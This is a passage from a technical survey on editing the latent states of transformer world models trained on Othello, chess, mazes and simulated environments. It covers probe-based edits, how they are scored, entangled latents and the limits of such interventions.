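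Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Unlike in ordinary training, the probe's weights stay fixed and the activations change.

To score the result, Li and colleagues took the network's $N$ highest-ranked moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board. The error is the number of illegal moves in this list plus the number of legal moves missing from it. On the 4×4 board, $N$ is 4. An unedited network would rank a1, a3 and c1 highest, followed by some other square. Unless that square was d2 or b4, the list would contain two illegal moves and miss two legal ones, for an error of 4.

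Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that led to boards reachable in legal play and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. Edits starting at the fourth layer worked best, with an average error of 0.12 on reachable boards and 0.06 on unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 with no edit. Because the list always has $N$ entries, every illegal move in it displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at most 6% of the edits to reachable boards led to any error.

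The low error on unreachable boards is more surprising, since nothing in training resembled them. It suggests that the network computes legal moves from the board square by square rather than looking up familiar positions, although a hidden pathway could also produce correct moves.

### Which layers to edit

Step 3 repeats the edit to stop attention from restoring the original board. In one example from Li and colleagues, an edit changed the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, but the sixth layer restored the original colour. Repeating the edit at later layers prevented this. The starting layer also matters, because the first few layers don't yet encode a reliable board, and an edit that begins near the end leaves too little computation to work out the new legal moves.

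More recent work suggests that a single edit can be enough if it is made at the right layer. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained their own eight-layer Othello transformer and wrote the new board at only one layer. The edit succeeded after the fourth or fifth layer but failed after the sixth or any later layer.

Blocking attention to earlier positions from the seventh layer onwards raised the prediction loss by only 0.013, from about 2.03, whereas blocking it from the fifth layer or earlier raised it by at least 0.258. The network has apparently extracted the necessary information from the move history by about the fifth layer. If an edit comes too early, later layers still add evidence for the original board, and if it comes too late, the network has already begun computing moves from that board.

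This account doesn't fully explain why the sixth layer undid the edit on C4. The two networks come from different training runs, and the two methods change the activations by different amounts. Either difference could explain the discrepancy.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the same network encodes the board linearly when discs are labelled by whether they belong to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white.

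A little algebra shows why this defeats a linear probe for colour. Let $m$ be $+1$ for one of my discs and $-1$ for one of yours, and let $t$ be $+1$ when Black is about to move and $-1$ when White is. Then the colour of the disc is

$$c = t \cdot m,$$

with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white. A linear probe can only add up weighted inputs, so it can't compute this product, but a probe with a hidden layer can. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for black, white and empty.

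Some of that accuracy can be reached without tracking flips. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers only on which player had placed each disc, without simulating flips, and they classified about 80% of squares correctly. A linear probe for black and white scored only 74%, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%, compared with 81% from disc placement alone.

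With a linear probe, the edit no longer needs gradient descent. To turn one of your discs into one of mine, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction $p_{\text{mine}}$ for that square to the residual stream at every layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,p_{\text{mine}}.$$

This gave an average error of 0.10 over 1,000 cases, slightly below the gradient method's 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction, which erases a disc, was about as effective.

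| Edit | Error without edit | Error with edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, disc colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, disc colour after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Nanda and colleagues, "flipped" direction | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The last row of the table shows a weaker result. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for "this move turned the disc over". Subtracting it should make the network predict the moves that would be legal if the disc had kept its old colour. This edit reduced the error by 71%, from 1.686 to 0.486, whereas the colour edit reduced it by 96%. The network evidently uses the "flipped" direction, but a disc's colour also has its own direction, which this edit leaves in place. Editing a variable that only helps to determine the board may therefore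 change the board only partly.

Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which a probe classified all 64 squares correctly and the first at which the network's top moves were all legal. From about move 30, the top moves sometimes became legal at an earlier layer than the board became fully decodable, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern held when the probe had to classify only 90% of the squares correctly, or only the squares that make each move legal. Late in the game, most of the few empty squares left are legal moves, so the network may be able to guess well without representing the whole board.

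Editing the board after move 30 still reduced the error from 1.988 to 0.112, which would be surprising if the network's legal-move predictions didn't depend on the board at that stage. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several routes to the legal moves, or that early layers produce a rough prediction which later layers refine using the board. Either way, an edit can succeed even when the prediction also depends on something besides the edited variable.

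Such edits don't always work on networks that encode the board. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller versions, including one with a single layer and a single attention head that still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Its encoding of the board was as readable as the one in the first layer of the larger networks, but edits showed that the network didn't use this encoding to predict the next move.

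### Several edits at once

A linear probe for the whole board is a collection of 192 separate directions, one for each of the 64 squares in each of its three states. Nothing in the probe records that "black on a1" and "black on a2" have a colour in common. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that does. It learns a vector $r_s$ for each square, a vector $f_c$ for each state (mine, yours or empty), and a linear map $M$ that turns the latent state $h$ into a matrix. The score for state $c$ on square $s$ is

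$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top M(h)\, f_c.$$

The name comes from the tensor product, which here means the table of all products between the entries of a square vector and the entries of a state vector. To change square $s$ from state $c$ to $c'$, one changes the matrix by

$$\Delta = r_s\,(f_{c'} - f_c)^\top$$

and uses the pseudoinverse of $M$ to find the smallest change in the latent state that would produce $\Delta$. Lee and colleagues rescaled this change and added it at every layer, again only at the last position. To edit several squares, they summed the changes before converting them.

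With 52 numbers per square and two per state, the probe reached 99% accuracy using 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probe. Two numbers per state are enough for three states because only the differences between the states' scores affect the classification. The square vectors reflect the layout of the board, as about 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors are also its neighbours on the board.

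Error counts were close to zero for single edits and remained so when Lee and colleagues combined several. The old linear directions did just as well, so the new probe doesn't make edits more faithful. Changes to different squares add up without much interference, which is useful for counterfactuals because researchers can test boards that differ from the real one by more than one disc. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself computes with tensor products.

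### One board format for several games

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) asked whether edits transfer between games. They trained transformers on mixtures of two games with different rules. In the NoMidFlip variant, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line turn over. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear from the board, and a player may place a disc next to any disc of the same colour. The games use the same move tokens, so the input does not explicitly identify the game being played.

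Chawla and colleagues trained separate linear probes for each game and used the probe from one to edit the board in the other. These probes worked nearly as well as the matching ones, even between standard Othello and DelFlank, whose probe directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.67 (1 would mean identical directions). A direction therefore doesn't have to match the network's own encoding exactly to produce the right moves, so a successful edit is only modest evidence that the direction is the best description of the variable.

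An edit to a mixed network can get the rules wrong as well as the board. The same opening moves can be legal in both standard Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards, so the reference counterfactual depends on the game. Chawla and colleagues found a small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers that determines which game's rules the network applies. Without any edit, standard Othello moves received 48% of the probability on moves legal in only one of the two games. Pushing these components towards standard Othello raised that share to 68%, and pushing them towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%.

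Adding a direction for the game NoMidFlip at the fifth layer alone shifted the predicted moves towards that game but hardly changed the accuracy of its board probe in later layers. A researcher who checked only the board probe after such an edit would see almost no effect, even though the network had begun to predict moves by different rules.

### Rules under which edits fail

Brodjian and colleagues trained the same architecture on standard Othello and three simpler games to find out whether these edits work because of the transformer or because of the game. In two of the simpler games, players may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, one with flips and one without. The third keeps Othello's placement rule but doesn't flip trapped discs.

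For each game, the colour of one disc was changed in 1,000 positions, using three methods. The first uses a linear probe to edit the latent state once. The second follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe and edits the state at every layer from a starting layer onwards. The third, the inverse map, is a network trained to produce the latent state from the board, and it overwrites the entire vector at one layer.

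Their main score, the Edit Index, covers just the squares whose legality the edit should change. Let $d_{\text{edit}}$ be the distance between the network's new probabilities on these squares and the correct ones for the edited board, and $d_{\text{orig}}$ the distance to the correct ones for the original board. Then

$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{\text{orig}} - d_{\text{edit}}}{d_{\text{orig}} + d_{\text{edit}}}.$$

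The index is $+1$ if the prediction matches the edited board and $-1$ if it matches the original. At $+0.82$, the prediction is about ten times closer to the edited board than to the original. In the table below, probe skill is the share of a trivial guesser's errors that a linear probe avoids.

| Rules | Probe skill | Linear probe edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
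| Adjacent placement, with flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

Edits failed most completely in a game where the board was perfectly readable from the network's latent state. In that game, the discs always fill the same checkerboard, only in a different order, so a disc's colour follows from its square. The training data therefore contain no examples of how a disc of the other colour would affect play there, and the network does not need to represent colour separately from position.

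The game with adjacent placement and no flips is more puzzling because its legal moves do depend on colour. Edits based on a probe failed there in every version of the test. The inverse map worked on single discs only when Brodjian and colleagues trained it on positions from the same point in the game as the edit, which raised its index to $+0.86$. Even then, it failed when the other player was about to move. The network responds to colour, but apparently not through a board encoding that stays the same from move to move.

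Brodjian and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that a network only has to preserve the differences between histories that affect what comes next. In standard Othello, a single move can change many discs, so the board is a complicated function of the moves, and it is useful for the network to compute the board once and base every prediction on it. With simpler rules, the network can take shortcuts instead. This remains a hypothesis, but the experiment is good reason not to assume that edits will work in another environment because they work in Othello.

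Reachability, by contrast, made little difference under the standard rules. An exhaustive search found that 441 of the edited boards could arise in a legal game and 555 could not. The gradient edit scored $+0.84$ on the reachable boards and $+0.82$ on the unreachable ones. This agrees with the low errors Li and colleagues found on unreachable boards.

### Deleting a chess piece

The early Othello edits worked well in networks trained on random games but poorly in one trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human dataset, about 133,000 games, was too small. He trained 8-layer and 16-layer transformers on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, written as text that the networks process one character at a time. Linear probes recovered the contents of a square with 99.1%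 and 99.6% accuracy, respectively.

For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found the piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the latent state, for example by subtracting the "my pawn on c2" direction at several layers. He left the text of the game unchanged, then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal without that piece.

| Network | Legal without the piece, no edit | Legal without the piece, after edit | Legal on the real board, after edit |
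|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |

On its own, the rise from about 41% to 92% could mean only that the network stopped moving the deleted piece. A network that did this but still treated the square as occupied would usually pass, because most other moves remain legal. The last column is better evidence that the square became empty. After the edit, 14.6% of the larger network's moves were illegal on the real board, while 8.0% were illegal with the piece gone. So at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only without the piece, such as moving a queen to the vacated square.

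In Karvonen's example, deleting the pawn on c2 also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output. The choice of layer mattered here too. When he edited a single layer of the smaller network, 85.5% of moves were legal if he edited the fifth layer, but only 7.7% if he edited the first and 42.5% if he edited the last.

### What the legal-move score leaves out

The Othello error counts look much better than the chess results, but part of the difference comes from the scoring. The Othello score takes the network's top $N$ moves, where $N$ is the true number of legal moves, and ignores how much probability each one receives. Suppose the edited board has four legal moves, and the network gives each of them a probability of 0.16 and three illegal moves 0.12 each. Its top four moves are all legal, so the error is zero, but a sampled move would be illegal 36% of the time. Karvonen's test,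 which samples moves, would detect the problem.

Lee and colleagues avoid supplying $N$ by counting every move with a probability above 0.01 as a prediction. In the example, this would give three errors. Brodjian and colleagues compare the full set of probabilities with the ideal ones. On standard Othello, their edits removed between 62% and 72% of the error that the unedited prediction would have had. Roughly a third of the error thus remained in a setting where all three methods count as successful. Li and colleagues edited a different network, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but an error count near zero shouldn't be taken to mean that the counterfactual is nearly perfect.

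An edit also needs a strength, $\alpha$, and the way a study chooses it can inflate the result. For each test case, Lee and colleagues tried every combination of ten strengths, from 0.25 to 2.5, across the edited squares, which gives 100 combinations for two edits and 1,000 for three. Picking the best combination requires knowing the legal moves on the edited board, which is what the edit was supposed to predict. The near-zero errors show that suitable strengths exist, but not that anyone could find them without already knowing the legal moves.

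In Karvonen's experiments, 92% of the larger network's moves were legal with one fixed edit strength. When he searched for a strength that worked for each move, about 98% were legal, which he presents as an upper bound. He also tried a rule that sets the strength from the probe's output, without using the answer, and it did one or two percentage points worse than the fixed strength. Chawla and colleagues also used a fixed strength, and Brodjian and colleagues found that choosing their settings on separate validation cases didn't change their conclusions. The basic result therefore doesn't depend on tuning each case.

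A more serious limit is that none of these studies scores any Othello move beyond the first one after an edit. In October 2026, Brodjian and colleagues still described scoring edits over rollouts as a next step, so a test of later moves may not exist yet.

On the 4×4 board, such a test could reveal an edit that passes the usual test but disappears one move later. Suppose the edit to b2 works, and White plays c1, which is legal with or without the edit. Black should then have two legal moves, d1 and d3. But the network's input still lists the original moves, which leave b2 black. If the network works out the next position from that list, it will also predict d2 and d4.

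White might instead play b4, which is legal only on the edited board. The list of moves would then contain an illegal one, and the training data doesn't determine how the network should continue. If the software keeps the edited vectors in memory, the network could use them at later positions, which might preserve some of the change. But the vectors at all earlier positions would still describe the original game.

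Brodjian and colleagues observed this kind of reversal in Rayworld, a simulated world where two discs drift at constant speed and the network receives a one-dimensional image of them at each step. In 32 test cases, they used the inverse map to move one disc to a new position. The Edit Index was $+0.61$ for the next frame but $-0.63$ for the one after, when the prediction had largely returned to the original path. The new frame showed the disc in its new position, but all the earlier frames were inconsistent with that position.

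They made the edit last by also replacing the earlier frames. Rayworld's motion is reversible, so they calculated where the moved disc would have been at each earlier step, wrote those states into the network one at a time, and used the network's predictions as the new history. The edit then persisted through a 15-step rollout, although the rewritten frames drifted somewhat from the correct ones.

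Othello is harder to run backwards. If the edited board is reachable, a researcher can search for a legal game that leads to it and compare the edit with the native counterfactual state. The comparison would need several games per board because, as Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) note in *From States to Dynamics*, networks trained on championship games can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board.

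A test over many moves would also need to measure the unedited network's error at each step. Cao and colleagues found that, for the network trained on random games, the probability it gives to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

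## Entangled latents: when one edit changes several things

Suppose a world model tracks two cars on a busy road, one behind the other. Let $x$ be the speed of the leading car and $y$ the speed of the follower, each measured relative to its average. Traffic moves in waves, so the two speeds tend to rise and fall together. To find out what would happen if the leading car were going faster, a researcher should change only $x$ at the moment of the edit. The follower may speed up a few seconds later, but that change has to come from the rollout. An edit that raises both speeds at once simulates what would happen if the traffic as a whole were faster.

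One possible cause is entanglement, which means the latent state is arranged so that changing one variable also changes others. But the same error can occur when the latent state keeps the two speeds perfectly separate, if the researcher uses a probe to choose the direction of the edit.

### Why a good probe can make a bad edit

Let the latent state have one coordinate per car, each holding that car's speed plus independent noise:

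$$z_1 = x + \varepsilon_1, \qquad z_2 = y + \varepsilon_2.$$

Both speeds and both noise terms have variance 1, and the speeds have a correlation of 0.8. With $\Sigma_z$ for the covariance matrix of the latent state, the least-squares probe for $x$ has the weights

$$w = \Sigma_z^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(z, x) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.8\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.405\\ 0.238\end{pmatrix}.$$

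The probe gives some weight to the follower's coordinate because $z_1$ is noisy and the follower's speed is further evidence of the leader's. This weighting is the best linear way to read $x$. But adding a multiple of $w$ to the latent state changes both coordinates. An edit large enough to raise $z_1$ by 1 also raises $z_2$ by $0.238/0.405 \approx 0.59$, so the rest of the network receives a state in which the follower has sped up too.

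Neuroscientists met this problem when interpreting classifiers trained on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish filters from patterns in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements, while a pattern gives the strength of the signal in each measurement. A filter has to cancel noise as well as pick up the signal, so it may put a large weight on a measurement that contains no signal.

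In one of their examples, two classes of recordings differ only in the first of two channels. The noise in the two channels is correlated, so the second channel helps cancel the noise in the first, and the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The classifier's output correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. An edit along the classifier's weights would move the second channel, which doesn't differ between the classes, twice as far as the first.

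To convert filters into patterns, let the columns of $W$ be the weights of one or more probes and $\hat s = W^\top z$ their outputs. Then the patterns are the columns of

$$A = \Sigma_z\, W\, \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}.$$

For a single probe, this is proportional to the covariance between each coordinate and the probe's output. In the classifier example, it gives the correct direction, $(1, 0)$.

For the two cars, however, the conversion makes the edit worse. The pattern for $x$ alone is proportional to $(1, 0.8)$, since the follower's coordinate does vary with the leader's speed. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate correlated sources. A better approach is to fit the latent state to the true values of both variables at once:

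$$z \approx a_x\, x + a_y\, y.$$

The encoding direction of $x$ is the vector $a_x$ by which the latent state changes when $x$ rises by 1 and $y$ stays the same. In the example, $a_x = (1, 0)$.

| Direction of the edit | Change in $z_1$ | Change in $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the probe for $x$ | 1 | 0.59 |
| Pattern computed for $x$ alone | 1 | 0.80 |
| Direction that leaves the output of a probe for $y$ unchanged | 1 | −0.59 |
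| Encoding direction, fitted to $x$ and $y$ together | 1 | 0 |

The third row shows an alternative, which is to train a second probe for $y$ and find an edit that changes only the first probe's output. Raising the estimate of $x$ by 1 in this way takes a change of about $(3.78, -2.22)$. The probe for $y$ gives some weight to the leader's coordinate, so the edit must lower the follower's coordinate to keep that probe's output constant. Applying the formula for $A$ to the two probes together gives the same direction. Both probes then output exactly the intended values, but on average the model would form such a state only if the leader had sped up by 3.78 and the follower had slowed by 2.22.

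The encoding direction is the right one for the edit because, on average, it reproduces the native counterfactual state. The prediction may still be wrong. If later layers combine the coordinates as the probes do, they will treat a rise of 1 in the leader's speed as a rise of only 0.40, plus a rise of 0.24 in the follower's speed. The same error would occur with a real observation, so it comes from the model rather than the edit.

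The probe's weights point along the encoding direction when the variables are uncorrelated with each other and the latent coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances. With a correlation of 0 between the two speeds, the weights become $(0.5, 0)$, which is along that direction. Haufe and colleagues say that brain recordings hardly ever have uncorrelated channels. A researcher with a simulator can train the probe on situations in which the variables are independent, but correlated noise can still turn the weights away from the encoding direction, as in the classifier example.

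An imperfect direction may still be good enough, as the probes that worked across different versions of Othello suggest.

### Side effects that an edit should have

If an edit moves the leading car forward by ten metres, the gap between the cars must also grow by ten metres. Keeping the old gap would make the latent state inconsistent. A selectivity score that counts the gap as a variable to preserve would therefore penalise the correct edit.

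Whether a side effect is legitimate depends on whether the other variable is defined in terms of the edited one, not on how correlated the two are. Moving the leader must change the gap, even though the leader's position may be almost uncorrelated with the gap across many traffic scenes. The two cars' speeds are strongly correlated, but an edit to one should not change the other at first.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) use a more intricate case, a simulated arm with two joints, as one of three test environments in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. The arm's state consists of two joint angles, two joint velocities and the offset between the fingertip and a target. Turning a joint moves the fingertip, so the offset has to change too. If the offset stayed the same, the target would have had to move with the fingertip.

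Editing the offset itself does not specify a single counterfactual, because either the arm or the target could have moved. Even if the target stays where it is, two sets of joint angles can usually put the fingertip in the desired place, one with the elbow up and one with it down. The researcher has to choose one of them before comparing the edit with a reference counterfactual.

Some variables make sense only as a group. The same study represents a pendulum's angle by its cosine and sine, whose squares must sum to 1. Moving the pendulum from upright to 60 degrees changes the pair from $(1, 0)$ to about $(0.5, 0.87)$. Changing the cosine alone would give $(0.5, 0)$, which corresponds to no angle.

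An edit doesn't always have to change a derived quantity directly. Moving the leader is enough if later layers compute the gap from the two positions, but if the latent state already stores the gap separately, the old value will remain until something overwrites it. This probably also explains why single-layer edits to the Othello board failed when they were made too late.

### Connections in a maze

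In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) found a single probe direction that mixed two features of the latent state. They trained transformers to solve mazes on grids of up to 7×7 cells, each with exactly one solution. The input lists the maze's connections in random order, each as a pair of neighbouring cells followed by a semicolon, then gives the start and the target. The network outputs the path one cell at a time.

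The two networks each have six layers and about 19 million parameters. "Stan" learned a separate vector for every position in the input and solved 96.6% of mazes. "Terry" encodes positions by rotating vectors inside the attention mechanism and solved 94.3%. In both, attention heads in the first layer copy information about each pair of connected cells to the semicolon that follows it, so the semicolons are a natural place to edit the maze.

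Earlier attempts to edit such networks with linear probes had little success. In Stan, two features together indicate a connection. One is specific to that connection, and the other is generic, appearing at semicolons for all connections. A probe trained to detect the connection can use both, so moving the latent state along the probe's direction also changes the generic feature. Spies and colleagues think this is why the probe edits failed.

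They separated the features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that turns a latent vector into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and reconstructs the vector from that list. Here the list was four times as long as the vector. Each number is meant to stand for one meaningful feature. Replacing the original latent vectors with the reconstructions did not change the transformers' behaviour, so the SAE had kept the relevant information.

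It was harder to identify which of these features represented a given connection. Spies and colleagues first compared mazes with and without the connection, but this worked only in some cases, because a new connection can change the solution and therefore also the features that represent the path. They then trained a decision tree for each connection, using 10,000 examples, half of them with the connection present. Each tree predicts whether the connection is present by testing SAE features one at a time, and those features are the candidates for editing. In Terry, a single feature was enough for each connection.

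Spies and colleagues added a connection by setting its feature, at every semicolon, to the highest value observed in a small sample of mazes. They removed a connection by setting its feature to zero. Using 200 examples for each connection, they checked whether the transformer followed the path that would be correct in the altered maze. Adding connections worked better than removing them. They suggest that the networks rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence.

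The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than it first appears. All removals failed in Stan, but Stan couldn't solve mazes with more connections than its training mazes had, so it already failed on the test mazes before the edit. Only Terry therefore allows a fair comparison of adding and removing connections. The two edits also differ greatly in extent. Adding a connection writes a strong signal at every semicolon, whereas removing one changes little except at the semicolon where the feature was active. The cells of the removed connection also remain in the input, so later layers may be able to recover them.

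The additions to Stan are more informative. They worked in 35% of cases, even though Stan would have failed if the extra connection had been listed in the input, because its learned position vectors don't cope with a longer input. The edit avoids this problem by adding the connection without adding tokens, so the comparison with the native counterfactual state is misleading here.

### States that the model has merged

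A world model can also lack the distinctions an edit needs. This is easy to miss when a test covers only the next step, since different situations may have the same immediate consequences.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. Suppose each column holds six discs, and the first column contains three discs on one board and four on another. Players can legally drop a disc into that column on both boards. After two more discs, it is full on the second board but has room for one more on the first. An edit that removes a disc from that column on the second board should therefore not change which moves are legal until two more discs have been dropped there. If the columns held 1,000 discs each, a predictor that ignored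 the board and gave every column equal probability would predict a legal move more than 99% of the time.

Their tests use longer continuations. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and measures the model's recall and precision. Some continuations are legal in only one of the two states, and recall is the share of these that the model also allows after only one history. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct.

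The researchers applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for Manhattan taxi rides, and to the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on championship games.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, shortest paths with varied traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
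| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three Manhattan networks chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection in over 90% of cases. Neither result predicted the low scores in the table.

Low compression and low distinction cause different problems for an edit. The network trained on random walks separates different states well, but for half of the states, the continuations it allows depend on the route taken there. An edit that works after one route may fail after another. A network with low distinction recall often allows the same continuations in situations where they should differ, so even changing the right variable may have no effect.

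The two Othello networks differ in the same way as they did in the early edits, which worked well only with random games. Vafa and colleagues also replaced 10% of each network's moves with other legal moves chosen at random. The network trained on random games still completed 97% of games legally, compared with 5% for the one trained on championship games. An edited rollout can take a network away from the sequences it usually produces in much the same way.

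These tests examine only the network's inputs and outputs, so they can't show whether a distinction is missing from the latent state or whether later layers don't use it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) approach the question by giving each state a random label of 0 or 1, training the network further on a few labelled examples, and checking its labels for new inputs. A network that has learned to work with board positions should give two games the same label if they lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to different boards. The Othello networks instead tended to generalise according to the set of legal next moves, which different boards can share.

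The successful edits show that the network trained on random games still represents the board. The legal moves may be easier to learn in new training. But the finding is a reason not to assume that every part of an edit to the board will affect every later use of the latent state.

When the distinction really is missing, no edit can restore it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider rule out this case in their definition of a faithful world model. Let $r(s)$ be the latent state that the model forms in the real state $s$. They require $r$ to be injective, so different real states always give different latent states. If instead $r(s_1) = r(s_2)$ for two different real states, the latent state for $s_1$ is already the native counterfactual state for $s_2$. The correct edit therefore changes nothing, and the model makes the same predictions for both.

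Speed is an obvious candidate for such a loss, since a single image shows where a pole is but not how fast it is swinging. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested this with LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2, an agent whose latent model learns partly from rewards, on CartPole, where an agent moves a cart to swing a pole upright. With one frame as input, a probe for the velocities had about 130% of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels, so the latent state contained no usable information about speed. Three frames reduced the error to 10–11% of the control's, and supplying the true velocities reduced it to 1–2%.

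In the one-frame models, the encoder gives a still pole and a swinging one the same embedding if they look the same at that instant. The embedding doesn't encode the pole's speed, so a better probe can't help a researcher change that speed in the embedding.

### What training leaves undetermined

Keeping every distinction isn't enough to give each variable its own coordinate. The other half of the faithfulness condition is that predicting in the latent state must agree with encoding the real next state. With $f$ for the true dynamics and $\hat f$ for the model's,

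$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)).$$

Any invertible map $T$ defines a second model, with $r' = T \circ r$ and $\hat f'(z, a) = T(\hat f(T^{-1}(z), a))$. This model also satisfies the condition, and it gives identical predictions if its decoder first undoes $T$. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't determine what any single coordinate stands for.

Extra terms in the training loss may narrow the choice without settling it. Suppose a model has to keep its latent coordinates independent, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. Rotating two such coordinates by 45 degrees gives

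$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2},$$

which are again independent and standard Gaussian. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ stood for two cars' speeds, $u_1$ would stand for the overall speed of the traffic and $u_2$ for the difference between the cars. Both descriptions are reasonable, and the observations can't favour either. But raising $u_1$ by 1 raises both cars' speeds by about 0.71, so only someone who already knew the meaning of $u_1$ could use it safely.

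Any method that finds variables without labels has to add an assumption. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about separating brain recordings into sources, where different assumptions generally lead to different sources. An SAE assumes that only a few features are active at a time. This assumption suits the maze transformers, where each semicolon follows a single connection, but it is less natural for a car's speed, which always has some value.

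Labels from a simulator solve much of the problem, because a researcher can use them to fit the encoding direction in whatever coordinates the model uses. Another method uses interventional data. If the simulator produces many pairs of scenes that differ only in the leader's speed, subtracting one latent state from the other in each pair and averaging the differences gives the encoding direction of $x$ directly. This helps when two cars almost always speed up together in ordinary recordings, which makes their effects hard to separate by regression, because only the leader's speed differs within each pair.

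The quality of the pairs depends on the intervention used to produce them. Opening the throttle changes a car's engine noise and fuel level as well as its speed, so recorded actions seldom isolate one variable. If the latent state encodes speed nonlinearly, the direction also depends on the starting point, so the pairs have to cover the situations in which the researcher wants to make edits. Even a perfectly controlled pair may differ in derived quantities, since adding a connection to a maze can change the path through it. Whether the edit should include these derived changes depends on whether later layers will recompute them.

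Even labels don't guarantee that a model has learned a usable encoding. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed CartPole's five state variables through an invertible nonlinear map, which loses no information, before giving them to LeWorldModel. With one layer of mixing, a nonlinear probe for position had about 0.5% of the control's error, and a planner using the model solved the task. With two layers, the probe's error rose above 1.5% of the control's and the planner failed. That error is still small, but planning depends on the whole rollout, which also became less accurate.

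### When the map does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that when an encoding may be nonlinear, searching for it with a more flexible tool can make a successful edit meaningless.

They study distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Suppose the algorithm has an intermediate variable $v$. The method works as follows:

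1. Apply an invertible map $\phi$ to the latent state and reserve some of the resulting coordinates for $v$.
2. Run the network on two inputs and replace the reserved coordinates from the first run with those from the second.
3. Apply $\phi^{-1}$ and let the network finish the first run.
4. Train $\phi$ so that the output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap of $v$.

The score is the share of new swaps for which the outputs match. Originally, $\phi$ could only rotate or reflect the latent space. Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ is unrestricted, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network under five conditions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, the network must solve the task, and its layers must fit the order of the algorithm's steps. Each layer must also give different inputs different latent states and, for every possible output, have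 a latent state that leads to it.

The condition about different inputs helps explain the result. If the latent state completely identifies the input, a flexible enough $\phi$ can work like a lookup table. For each pair of inputs, it can send the swapped coordinates to some latent state from which the network happens to produce the right answer, even if the network never computed $v$.

This happens in practice, even when the network can't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people and then say that one gave something to the other. A language model has to complete the sentence with the recipient's name. In their algorithm, $v$ records whether the two names appear in the same order both times. With a nonlinear $\phi$, Pythia language models of every size tested matched the algorithm perfectly before any training.

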